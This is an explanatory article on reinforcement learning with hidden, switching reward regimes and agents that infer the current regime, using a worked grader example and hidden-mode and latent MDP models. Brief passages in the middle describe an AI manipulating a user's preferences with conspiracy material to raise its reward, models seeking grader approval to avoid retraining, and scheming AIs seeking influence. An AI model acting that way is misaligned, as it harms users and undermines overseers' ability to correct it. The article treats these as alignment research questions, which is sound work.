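# Rewards that switch between hidden regimes, and agents that infer the current one

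## What it means for a reward to switch between hidden regimes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, by scoring what it does. The score is the reward, and training favours behaviour that earns more of it. Most work in the field assumes that the reward function, the rule that produces the score, stays the same, but it often changes. A person who grades a language model's answers may want brevity for a while and detail later. *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Yeung and Zhang, uses the example of a lift controller that faces a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet hours, and can tell which is under way only from the pattern of calls.

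In both cases the environment moves among a few recurring conditions, called regimes (sometimes modes). A regime is a reward function, possibly with its own dynamics, that can be active at a given time. It is hidden if nothing in the agent's input names it, so the agent has to rely on cues. A cue is anything in the input whose probability depends on the regime. Past rewards, changes in the surroundings and lines in a prompt can all be cues.

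### States, rewards and beliefs

The standard model of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, knowing the earlier history would not improve any prediction. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, can therefore be a mapping from the current state to an action.

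The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected total reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) replaces the total with the average reward per step for tasks with no natural end. The average is the more convenient measure when the reward keeps switching.

From the agent's point of view, a hidden regime breaks the Markov property, because two moments that look identical may require different actions. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this situation by giving the agent observations that depend on the true state but don't fully reveal it. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building. If the robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, so it needs a memory to act differently in them.

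The agent should remember a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given its evidence. In a small example, four squares lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would hit the end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief across the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again, still without seeing the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the agent is probably on the fourth square.

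A properly computed belief summarises the agent's past actions and observations so completely that no further detail about them would help it earn more reward. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the single most probable state is not an adequate substitute, because an agent that is very uncertain about where it is may do best to stop and look for a landmark, and it needs the full belief to know how uncertain it is.

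When rewards switch between hidden regimes, the agent can sometimes observe the state fully, so that only the regime is hidden. Its belief then assigns a probability to each regime, and with two regimes the probability of one is enough. Choi and colleagues call this model a hidden-mode MDP when the regime changes at random, regardless of what the agent does.

### A grader with two preferences

Suppose an agent answers questions, one per step, and chooses only whether to answer briefly or at length. In regime 1 the grader prefers short answers, and in regime 2 long ones. Each answer earns either 1 or 0, with these probabilities of earning 1:

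| | Regime 1 | Regime 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Long answer | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The regime changes from one step to the next with probability h = 0.05, the switching rate. A regime therefore lasts 20 steps on average, and over a long run the grader is in each regime half the time. The agent is not told when the regime changes, and its actions do not affect the switching.

A policy that always answers briefly averages 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 per step. Always answering at length or choosing by coin toss gives the same average. A policy that could observe the current regime would average 0.8, since even the preferred length fails one time in five. Information about the regime can therefore add at most 0.3 per step here.

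The reward is also the agent's only evidence about the regime, and it is noisy. An agent giving the preferred length still gets a reward of zero about every fifth step by chance, while the regime changes only about every twentieth step. A single zero is therefore some evidence of a change, but far from proof.

Even a crude rule that uses only the last reward improves the average. For example, an agent can repeat the last length if it earned 1 and otherwise switch. With probability 0.8, a right choice earns 1 and the agent repeats it, and with the same probability a wrong choice earns 0 and the agent switches to the right one. After each step, the agent therefore settles on the length that suited the grader with probability 0.8. The regime may change before the next answer, which lowers the chance of a match to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The average reward is 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2,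 or about 0.66, so the rule achieves roughly half of the available gain.

### New weights or new evidence

The behaviour of a neural network agent depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on what the network receives as input or holds in memory. The agent can therefore keep up with a changing reward either through further training, which changes the weights, or by responding to new evidence while the weights stay fixed. Murphy makes the same distinction more generally, between the agent's internal state, which each observation updates, and the policy's parameters, which a learning algorithm updates on a slower time scale.

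The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines its scope by the distinction between continued training and adaptation through context. Run and Ding write the policy as π_θ(a | o, C), the probability of action a given the current observation o, the context C and the weights θ. The context is the record of past actions, rewards and other material the network can see. Continued training changes θ after new experience, while adaptation through context keeps θ constant and changes only C.

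Continued training works poorly when regimes recur. Choi and colleagues call the usual online approach memoryless because the agent has to relearn dynamics it has already learned when the environment returns to them. In the grader example, the agent would have to unlearn short answers and learn long ones within about 20 steps, then do the reverse. If the updates are too slow for that, they average over both regimes. The two lengths are equally good on average, so the resulting policy will probably earn 0.5.

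The repeat-or-switch rule has no such trouble, because only the last reward changes and the rule stays the same. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* that a network can acquire this kind of behaviour through training. In one of their tasks, which is close to the grader example, the agent chose between two options that gave a reward with probabilities p and 1 − p. The value of p jumped without warning during episodes of 100 steps, often in some episodes and rarely in others. The network's inputs were its last action, the last reward and the step number. They trained it on many such episodes and then froze its weights. In new episodes it still tracked the better option, and it lost less reward than the standard algorithms they compared it with.

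A fixed policy is one whose behaviour does not respond to evidence about the regime. A regime-following policy changes its behaviour to suit the regime the evidence points to, while its weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues call their trained network's policy fixed because its weights are frozen, but by these definitions it is regime-following. A fixed policy does not have to be simple. It can answer legal questions at length and arithmetic briefly, or mix the two lengths at random, as long as the grader's past scores do not affect its answers.

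An agent that is still in training can look as if it is following the regime when it is really passing through a series of fixed policies. Freezing the weights separates the two cases. Run and Ding's criterion for adaptation through context is then the natural check: whether an agent given the same observation with different histories changes its actions in the direction the histories support. The direction matters because the inverted grader rule, "switch after a 1, repeat after a 0", responds to evidence at every step but averages about 0.34, which is worse than ignoring the grader.

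An agent's memory can mislead it when regimes change, which is the main theme of Run and Ding's survey. If a task never changes, more history gives the agent more evidence. But after a regime change, recent history supports the wrong action, and older history from the last time the current regime was active may be a better guide. The agent therefore needs a way to give less weight to history that no longer applies.

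### What such a policy maximises

It is natural to describe a regime-following agent as one whose goal changes: it wants to write briefly, and then it wants to write at length. The same agent also fits a description in which nothing about its goal changes. Write m_t for the regime at step t. The quantity

J = expected sum over t of R_{m_t}(s_t, a_t)

scores each action by the reward function in force at the time. The reward function inside the sum varies, but J is one fixed quantity, and in the grader example the policy that maximises it is a regime-following one. From this angle the regime is just another fact about the world, like the weather for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, set up a related problem in this way. A hidden context determines the rewards and dynamics, and the objective is a single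 strategy that maximises accumulated reward across all contexts.

J is one of several fixed quantities an agent could maximise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call it the real-time reward objective in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, and compare it with alternatives. One alternative scores every step by the reward function that was active at the start. An agent that maximised this initial reward, and began under a grader who liked short answers, would keep writing short answers after the grader changed, and would still do well by that objective. Following the current regime is therefore the best behaviour only under an objective that scores each step by the regime active at the time.

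When the agent can influence the regime, maximising J also differs from adopting whichever reward function is current. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) observes that an agent maximising the reward it receives then has an incentive to change the reward function, and contrasts this with an agent that judges its possible plans by the current reward function. Carroll and colleagues give a stylised example in which an AI system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy material. Bob's original preferences assign −100 to the first showing, but that showing changes his preferences so that they assign +100 to each later one. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises real-time reward shows him the material every time, whereas the best policy under his original preferences never shows it.

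In the grader example, the agent's actions have no effect on the regime. Given the same evidence, an agent that cares about total reward and an agent that adopts each regime's reward function as its own would therefore choose the same length at every step, so we couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour. If regime 2 instead gave a reward of 0.95 for the preferred length, and some action could trigger that regime, the agent that cares about total reward would have a reason to take that action. An agent in regime 1 that judged future answers by regime 1's reward function would not, because that function gives a low reward to the long answers it would produce in regime 2.

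Saying that an agent serves the current regime describes how its behaviour responds to evidence. It leaves open what the agent wants, or whether "wants" is a useful word for it. The repeat-or-switch rule, for example, follows the regime but contains no representation of a grader. Reward-seeking is a narrower idea. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition deliberately covers more than one motive. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or pursue approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that simply tries to do what they intended will behave the same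 way as both kinds of reward-seeker.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly lists several motives that fit the same well-rewarded behaviour. Some AIs might seek influence over their own deployed behaviour, or something closely tied to it, such as reward. Schemers would want that influence for what it could later bring them. Other AIs could be "kludges", with more specific drives that together happen to produce the behaviour training selects. Motive therefore seems to be a separate matter that needs its own evidence.

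The question of when training produces a regime-following policy at all is more tractable. A fixed policy is easier to represent and already earns 0.5 from the grader, so the incentive to learn anything better is a gain of at most 0.3 per step. The other question is which cues make regime-following possible. Without the past reward in the agent's input, the grader example contains no cue, so no policy can average more than 0.5, however capable the network. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in their bandit tasks (problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs), where performance fell to chance when they withheld the reward input.

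## Choosing a model of the switching reward

To infer the current regime, an agent needs a model of how many regimes there are, how they differ and how the reward switches between them. A designer can specify that model by hand, fit it to data or train a network to learn it implicitly. The assumptions matter in every case, because the same sequence of rewards can support different conclusions under different models.

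### The hidden-mode MDP

In 1999 Choi and colleagues defined the hidden-mode MDP as a set of ordinary MDPs that share their states and actions, plus a Markov chain that selects the active one. The definition has eight parts, shown here with their values in the grader example:

| Part | Meaning | Grader example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The regimes | Prefers short, prefers long |
| S | The visible states | A single state |
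| A | The actions | Short answer, long answer |
| X | x_mn, the probability that regime n follows regime m | 0.95 for no change, 0.05 for a change |
| Y | y_m(s, a, s′), the probability in regime m that action a in state s leads to s′ | Always 1 |
| R | A random reward with mean r_m(s, a) | Mean 0.8 or 0.2 |
| Π | The probability of each regime at the start | 0.5 each |
| Ψ | The probability of each state at the start | 1 |

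Five properties of tasks such as lift control motivated the definition:

1. The environment is always in exactly one of a small number of regimes, and each regime is a stationary MDP.
2. The agent cannot observe the regime and can only estimate it from past state transitions.
3. Regime changes are random and do not depend on what the agent does. A lift controller has no influence over a tea break on the tenth floor.
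4. Changes are infrequent.
5. There are many more states than regimes.

The definition does not require the last two, although both make the model easier to learn. The grader example has infrequent changes but only one state. It also lacks the second property, because its evidence comes from rewards.

Any hidden-mode MDP can be rewritten as a POMDP whose hidden states are pairs (m, s) of a regime and a visible state, where the agent observes only s. The probability of moving from (m, s) to (n, s′) after action a is the regime-change probability x_mn times the transition probability y_m(s, a, s′). With M regimes, N visible states and K actions, the POMDP has MN hidden states. A general POMDP learner estimates a separate probability for every pair of hidden states under every action, or M²N²K probabilities. A learner that uses the product structure needs only N²K transition probabilities for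 each regime and M² regime-change probabilities, for a total of N²MK + M².

The test problem of Choi and colleagues shows the difference. Roadworks block one side of a two-way road, so cars from the left and the right take turns on the other side. At each step, a controller chooses which direction to let through. The eight states record whether cars are waiting on the left, whether cars are waiting on the right, and which direction had the stop signal at the previous step. In the first of three regimes, cars are waiting on the left with probability 0.3 and on the right with probability 0.1. The second regime swaps these probabilities, and in the third both are 0.3. The regime transition probability is 0.1, and the controller receives a penalty of 1 if a car waits on the left or the right.

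With M = 3, N = 8 and K = 2, the hidden-mode form has 8² × 3 × 2 + 3² = 393 parameters and the general POMDP has 3² × 8² × 2 = 1,152. When there are many states the M² term hardly matters, so the saving approaches a factor of M. The grader example gains nothing, because with one state both counts come to 8. (Neither count includes the rewards.)

### Fitting the model to data

Choi and colleagues fit the parameters with a variant of the Baum-Welch algorithm, a standard method for models with hidden states. It starts from a guess at the parameters and a record of past states and actions, then alternates between two steps.

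The first step estimates the regimes. A forward pass through the record computes how well each regime at each moment fits the transitions up to then, and a backward pass does the same for later transitions. Combining the passes yields the probability of each regime at each moment, and of each pair of regimes at successive moments, given the whole record. The second step uses these probabilities as fractional counts. If regime 1 has probability 0.7 at some moment, the transition at that moment counts as 0.7 of an observation of regime 1. The new value of x_mn is the expected number of changes from m to n divided by the expected number of steps spent in m, and the new y_m(s, a, s′) is a similar ratio. The algorithm repeats both steps until every parameter changes by less than 0.0001.

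The version for general POMDPs works the same way but sums over all MN hidden states, while the hidden-mode version sums only over regimes because the record already contains the states.

Choi and colleagues gave both versions the same initial model and records of various lengths, up to about 5,000 steps. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random seeds and took medians. They measured computing time and error, with error defined as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both versions did poorly on very short records. The hidden-mode version improved substantially faster as the records grew, and it took much less computing time throughout. It could also learn models with several hundred states and a few regimes, which the POMDP version could not learn in a reasonable time. It kept its advantage when regimes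 changed frequently, though both versions needed more data.

The experiment measured the accuracy of the fitted model, but not how much reward an agent would earn with it. The method also needs the number of regimes in advance, and it does not address exploration, that is, which actions would make the record more informative. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001), a follow-up, took up the problem of finding a good policy and used the same structure to split the planning calculation into smaller parts. Its method beat a general POMDP solver by several orders of magnitude in both memory and speed.

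A more important limitation for switching rewards is that the published algorithm infers the regime from state transitions alone. That is enough for the traffic problem, where the three regimes share one cost rule and differ only in how cars arrive. In the grader example, the transitions are identical in both regimes, so they give no evidence about which regime is active. The natural fix is to multiply the probability of each observed transition by the probability of the observed reward under the same regime.

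### The main alternatives

Other models change one or more of the hidden-mode assumptions:

| Model | Hidden variable | When it changes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-mode MDP | One of a few regimes | At any step | Rewards and dynamics |
| Latent MDP | One of a few regimes | Only between episodes | Rewards and dynamics |
| Reward-mixing MDP | One of a few regimes | Only between episodes | Rewards |
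| Hidden semi-Markov-mode MDP | A regime and its remaining duration | When the duration runs out | Rewards and dynamics |
| Dynamic latent contextual MDP | A context, often a vector of numbers | Between sessions, unannounced | Rewards and dynamics |
| Hidden-parameter MDP (2013 form) | Continuous parameters | Between tasks, with the agent's knowledge | Dynamics |
| Dynamic-parameter MDP | Continuous parameters | Between episodes | Rewards and dynamics |

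### When the regime can change

In a latent MDP, the environment draws a regime at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) lists five other names for this model, including hidden-model MDP and contextual MDP, so a search for only one name will miss much of the work. The paper also shows that the data needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of regimes.

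In the latent MDP version of the grader example, each episode is a conversation of 20 answers with one grader, who prefers short answers with probability 0.5 and long ones otherwise. The reward table stays the same, and there is no switching rate. This model suits a service where each conversation is with a new person whose taste stays fixed. It leaves out changes of mind during a conversation and any tendency for one grader to resemble the last. The hidden-mode version allows both but ignores the boundary between conversations, because the chance of a change is 5% at every step, whether or not a new person has just arrived.

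The choice matters a lot if the grader changes mid-conversation. Each reward favours one regime over the other by 4 to 1 (0.8 against 0.2), and it favours the true regime with probability 0.8. An agent using the latent MDP accumulates this evidence. After 20 steps in regime 1, about 16 outcomes favour regime 1 and 4 favour regime 2, so the odds are 4¹² to 1, or about 17 million to 1. If the grader then switches to wanting long answers, the new evidence cancels the old only as fast as the old built up, so the agent needs about 20 more steps to get back to even odds, by which time the grader is due to change again.

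A hidden-mode MDP avoids this problem but makes a strong assumption about how long regimes last. If a regime has the same probability h of ending at every step, it lasts exactly d steps with probability h(1 − h)^(d−1), a geometric distribution. In the grader example, the average duration is 20 steps, but the most likely duration is one step, and nearly a quarter of regimes end within five. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014) object in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems* that this is unrealistic for lifts, where the controller decides every second or so and a rush hour can last for hours. A low h can match the average length of a rush hour but not how much that length varies.

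A hidden semi-Markov-mode MDP adds a duration function H(m, n, d), the probability that regime n lasts d steps when it follows regime m. The environment draws a duration when a regime begins and counts down to the next change, and the agent sees neither the regime nor the count. If a grader alternated between two preferences every 20 steps, an agent with this model could locate one change and predict the next. A hidden-mode MDP can represent the same grader only by treating each combination of preference and remaining steps as a separate regime. That requires 40 regimes instead of 2, and infinitely many if durations have no upper limit.

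The shape of the distribution matters less if the agent uses a simple estimator. Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching*, study one that averages the last m observations and picks the regime with the nearest mean. For two regimes, they prove that its probability of error is at most

P(m) + s(m − 1)/2,

where P(m) is the error when the whole window falls within one regime and s is the probability of a switch at any step. The proof requires the observations to be independent once the regimes are given, and to tend higher in one regime than in the other. It makes no assumption about durations beyond requiring that the statistics of the switching stay the same over time.

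In the grader example, each observation is the regime that the latest reward favours, and using a window amounts to taking a majority vote of the observations in it. A single observation is wrong 20% of the time. A majority vote of three is wrong at most 10.4% + 5% = 15.4% of the time, where the 5% allows for a switch within the window. This bound holds whether the regimes have fixed or geometric durations. With five observations it rises slightly to 15.8%, because a longer window is more likely to include a switch.

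A fuller model can do better than a window. When switches are rare and follow a Markov chain, and the noise is Gaussian, Pambukyan and Nersisyan find that the best window makes about twice as many errors as the exact belief calculation. A designer who knows only roughly how often the regime changes may still accept the extra errors.

In a dynamic latent contextual MDP, an episode consists of sessions, which are stretches of time with a fixed hidden context. *DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) uses this model for problems such as recommending films to a user whose tastes change. The agent does not know when a session ends. The ending probability is the same at every step, so session lengths are again geometric and Hadoux and colleagues' objection still applies. The main difference from the hidden-mode MDP is that the environment draws a new visible state along with each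 new context, so an abrupt jump in the state can be a cue that the context has changed. The grader example has only one state, so no jump can occur, and the two models are the same there if every new session switches to the other preference.

### What differs between regimes

A reward-mixing MDP is a latent MDP in which all regimes share the same dynamics, so only rewards can reveal the regime. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) shows why average rewards are not enough to learn such a model. In the latent version of the grader example, short and long answers both average 0.5, just as they would if the grader scored by coin toss.

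The correlations between rewards in the same conversation supply the missing information. Two short answers both earn 1 with probability ½(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.34, compared with 0.25 if the rewards were unrelated. For one short and one long answer, the probability is 0.16. These differ from 0.25 by +0.09 and −0.09, and the square root of 0.09 is 0.3, so each length's probability of earning 1 is 0.3 away from its average of 0.5 in each regime. The negative difference for the mixed pair means that the two lengths deviate in opposite directions. Short answers must therefore earn 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.3 in one regime and 0.5 − 0.3 in the other, and long answers the reverse.

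Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues apply the same algebra to every combination of state and action. In larger problems, some combinations can never occur in the same episode, so an agent can't observe how their rewards are correlated, and the data may not determine the model. They prove that an agent can still learn a near-optimal policy when there are two equally likely reward functions. Their definition allows any number of reward functions, and *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) studies this general form without assuming that the agent knows how likely each one is.

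Correlations between rewards can also help a designer choose between a latent and a hidden-mode MDP. Suppose a log contains the rewards for answers whose lengths were chosen at random. In the latent version, the covariance between the rewards for two short answers is 0.09 at any distance in the conversation. In the hidden-mode version with a switching rate of 0.05, each step between the answers multiplies the covariance by 0.9, so it is 0.081 for neighbouring answers and about 0.011 for answers 20 steps apart.

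Preferences may vary continuously. For example, a grader's ideal length could be anywhere between 20 and 500 words. A continuous hidden variable describes this more naturally than a long list of regimes. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, introduced such a model for tasks like swinging bats of different weights and lengths. Their original model does not describe switching rewards, because the reward function is the same for every bat, the parameters stay fixed during a task, and the agent knows when it has a new bat. Later authors kept the name but changed the assumptions. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the reward depends on the hidden parameter, which can also change during an episode.

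The dynamic-parameter MDP from *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) is closer to the grader's situation. Its parameters determine both rewards and dynamics. They stay fixed within an episode, then change between episodes to values that depend on the previous ones. One of the paper's examples is a robot that assists a person whose preferences gradually change. The agent can learn how the parameters tend to change and use this to predict their values at the start of each episode, whereas in a latent MDP every episode starts from the same prior probabilities.

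For choosing actions, the hidden variable needs only enough detail to separate conditions that call for different behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of a pole that a moving cart had to keep upright. This changed how the pole moved, but the best policy was still to push the cart towards the side on which the pole was falling. Similarly, an agent that can write only a short or a long answer gains nothing by distinguishing a grader who wants 40 words from one who wants 50. Choi and colleagues also expected a few regimes to bring most of the benefit in practice.

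### Averaging over the regimes

An agent can also learn without representing regimes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Amiri and Magnússon (2025) study how standard algorithms behave in that case. As in a hidden-mode MDP, an unobserved Markov chain selects among a finite set of MDPs, but they consider only policies that depend on the current visible state. They analyse temporal-difference learning, which estimates the discounted reward a given policy will earn, and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. By their theorems, both converge with probability one to the values of an averaged environment, which weights each regime by its long-run share of the time.

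The averaged grader gives a reward of 0.5 for either length. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning converges to a value of 5 for both, so its estimates favor neither length. The repeat-or-switch rule receives 0.66 per step from the same grader. Convergence is therefore no evidence that the agent follows the regime.

The averaging is exact when only rewards differ between regimes. Amiri and Magnússon also state it for regimes with different dynamics, but there it can fail if regimes persist. Suppose the designer adds the last answer and its reward to the visible state, so that a policy based on that state can follow the repeat-or-switch rule. The state now evolves differently in the two regimes, because a short answer is more likely to lead to "short, rewarded" in regime 1. The averaging formula still gives the rule a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Its true value, starting with no information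 about the regime, is 0.5 for the first step and about 0.66 for each later one, or about 6.5 in total after discounting. The formula gives too low a value because it treats the regime at each step as unrelated to the state, which now contains evidence about the regime.

Amiri and Magnússon also argue that inferring the regime is impossible in their setting, and prove that in the worst case no estimator beats random guessing. Their proof defines the agent's history as its states and actions, without the rewards, and uses an environment whose regimes share the same dynamics and change at random at every step. When the history includes rewards and regimes last 20 steps on average, the latest reward alone identifies the grader's current preference 80% of the time. The result is a reason to check that the input contains cues and that regimes persist, but it does not rule out inference where both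 conditions hold.

### When no regime returns

A hidden-mode MDP also requires that the agent's actions not affect regime changes. If a grader tires of long answers because the agent keeps writing them, the probabilities in X depend on the action. For such cases, Choi and colleagues suggest replacing the Markov chain over regimes with an MDP, which gives the agent some control over the regime it will face.

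The assumption that regimes recur is harder to drop. *Reinforcement learning in nonstationary environments* (Choi, 2000) limits the approach to environments whose dynamics repeat in some way, because remembering a regime helps an agent only if that regime returns. If a grader's ideal length fell by a few words every week, a hidden-mode MDP fitted to a year of its scores would divide the decline into a series of regimes, each visited once. The model would give no estimate of what follows the last regime, and the earlier ones would be of no further use.

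A one-way change can still recur from the agent's point of view if it happens many times. Liang and colleagues mention industrial robots whose parts gradually wear out. A single robot never returns to its earlier condition, but an agent trained on many robots may have seen each stage of wear before. A dynamic-parameter MDP might also handle a steady drift if its learned rule for how the parameters change still holds and the agent can work out the right behaviour for parameter values it has not yet met.

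If none of this applies, more general descriptions are available. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, describes a sequence of MDPs that change at random changepoints and need not recur. *Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (2026) allows a different reward function R_t at every step t. These definitions cover almost any environment, but they don't specify how one reward function relates to the next, so past rewards are informative only under a further assumption.

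The usual assumption is that the reward changes slowly. Continued training then makes sense, even though it did badly with a grader who switched every 20 steps. When the reward drifts slowly in one direction, recent experience nearly matches the current reward, and the agent loses little by forgetting older experience.

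## Inferring the current regime from cues

An agent that knows the parameters of a hidden-mode MDP only has to work out which regime is active now. It keeps a belief about the current regime and revises it after every step.

### Updating the belief

Let b(m) be the probability the agent gives to regime m just before it acts. It then acts and receives some evidence e, such as a reward, a new state or a line of text. The first step of the revision is Bayes' rule, which weights each regime by how well it predicted the evidence:

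p(m) = b(m) P(e | m) / Σ_k b(k) P(e | k)

Here P(e | m) is the probability of the evidence in regime m, given the state and the action. The second step allows for a change of regime before the next action:

b′(n) = Σ_m p(m) x_mn

As before, x_mn is the probability that regime n follows regime m.

*Regime Switching Bandits* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) gives both steps as a single formula for a problem much like the grader example, in which one hidden Markov chain sets the rewards of every option. In a latent MDP the regime can't change within an episode, so Kwon and colleagues' update for that model has only the first step. Without the second step, which makes old evidence fade, old evidence counts as much as new evidence.

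In the grader example, suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in regime 1, writes a short answer and earns 1. That outcome has probability 0.8 in regime 1 and 0.2 in regime 2, so the first step gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The second step gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If short answers keep earning 1, the belief rises as follows:

| Rewarded short answers in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
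|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in regime 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.9345 |

At the limit, each new success adds as much confidence as the possibility of a switch removes. The agent is then 98% sure which regime produced the last score, but less sure which will produce the next one. Even if it knew the last regime for certain, it would be only 95% sure that the same regime would produce the next score.

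Because of this ceiling, the agent's belief can reverse quickly. If a short answer earns 0 when the belief is 0.9345, the belief drops to 0.75 and the agent still prefers short answers. A second zero in a row lowers it to 0.44, and the agent then prefers long answers.

A short answer that earns 0 and a long answer that earns 1 both favour regime 2 by 4 to 1. The agent learns equally fast whichever length it writes, so it can always choose the length it believes is more likely to earn 1. In the long run this earns about 0.70 per step, compared with 0.66 for the repeat-or-switch rule and 0.8 for an agent that could observe the regime.

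### Assuming the wrong switching rate

How easily the agent changes its preferred length depends on the switching rate h it assumes. With h = 0.005, a run of successes raises the belief to as much as 0.993, and it then takes four failures in a row to reverse the preference. With h = 0.2, the belief cannot exceed 0.755, so a single failure always reverses the preference, and the agent behaves exactly like the repeat-or-switch rule.

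The approximate average rewards for two true switching rates are:

| Assumed rate | True rate 0.05 | True rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

An agent that assumes too low a switching rate is slow to notice a real change. In a regime that lasts 20 steps on average, it may write the wrong length for five or more steps. If it assumes too high a rate, it abandons the right length after ordinary bad luck. In this example, mistaking 0.05 for 0.005, or the reverse, lowers the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03 per step. Assuming that the regime never changes is much worse, because the average reward falls towards 0.5 over a long enough run.

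Zhou and colleagues prove a general bound on how far such errors can distort the agent's belief. The distortion stays below a fixed multiple of the errors in the estimated rewards and switching probabilities, however long the agent runs. The proof requires every regime to have some chance of following every other, so that the effects of old mistakes fade.

However, the multiple can be very large. With the grader's numbers, the formula allows the belief error to be almost 58,000 times the error in the switching probabilities. The belief error on this measure can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative here only if the agent already knows the switching probabilities almost perfectly. The table is a better guide to the effect of a moderate mistake in this example.

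The second step also applies when no evidence arrives. If the grader stops reporting scores, the belief's distance from 0.5 still shrinks by a tenth with each answer. After 20 unscored answers, a belief of 0.9345 has dropped to 0.55.

### Kinds of cue

The same update handles every kind of cue, since each enters through P(e | m). What differs is when the agent receives it, and whether it is still there after training:

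| Cue | Example | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | The last answer's score | If the designer includes it in the input | Only if someone still scores answers and the agent sees the scores |
| State transition | The user asks for a shorter version | Yes | Yes |
| Hint before acting | A tag that names the likely preference | If the designer supplies it | If the operator supplies it |
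| Explicit instruction | A request for one-sentence answers | If the training prompts include it | If someone writes it |
| Label revealed afterwards | A record of which preference the grader had | Often possible | Rare, and too late for the episode it describes |

Reinforcement learning algorithms use rewards to adjust the agent's weights, but this does not put the rewards in the agent's input, where they could serve as a cue to the current regime. Even a network that receives its past scores as input during training may lose its main cue in deployment if nobody scores its answers there.

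The agent can usually observe state transitions in both settings, because it needs to observe the state anyway. They help it infer the regime only if the regimes differ in their dynamics, as they would in the grader example if a dissatisfied user tended to ask for a rewrite.

An agent treats an explicit instruction as almost certain evidence of the current regime. Run and Ding separate observed task descriptions from hidden change points because an agent that reads a reliable description has little left to infer. But certainty is risky if the instruction can be wrong. In a latent MDP, a regime whose probability reaches zero stays at zero. In a hidden-mode MDP, the switching step restores a little probability to that regime, so later evidence can still correct the mistake.

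A label revealed afterwards can serve as a hint if the regime persists. If the agent learns which preference the grader had for the last answer, the grader will have the same preference for the next one with probability 0.95. In a latent MDP, each episode's regime is drawn independently, so the old label doesn't help the agent infer the next regime. It still helps the agent learn what the regimes are like.

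### A tag that is right 90% of the time

Suppose each conversation has one grader whose preference stays fixed, and a tag in the prompt names that preference correctly 90% of the time. Before reading the tag, the agent considers the two preferences equally likely. After reading a tag for short answers, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to regime 1 and writes a short answer.

If that answer earns 0, the evidence favours regime 2 by 4 to 1. The odds fall to 9 to 4, a belief of 0.69, and the agent should still follow the tag. If a second short answer earns 0, the odds become 9 to 16 and the belief 0.36. The two failures now outweigh the tag, so the agent should switch to long answers. It should also switch if the regime can change between answers with probability 0.05, in which case the belief ends at 0.356.

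The calculation counts the tag once, even though it stays in the prompt throughout the conversation. An agent that treated it as fresh evidence before each of three answers would multiply the odds by 9 three times and reach 729 to 1. It would then need five failures to change its mind. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs*, point out that a hint of this kind violates a standard POMDP assumption that observations at different steps are independent once the hidden state is known. The tag's errors are not independent, because a tag that is wrong at the first step stays wrong for the whole conversation.

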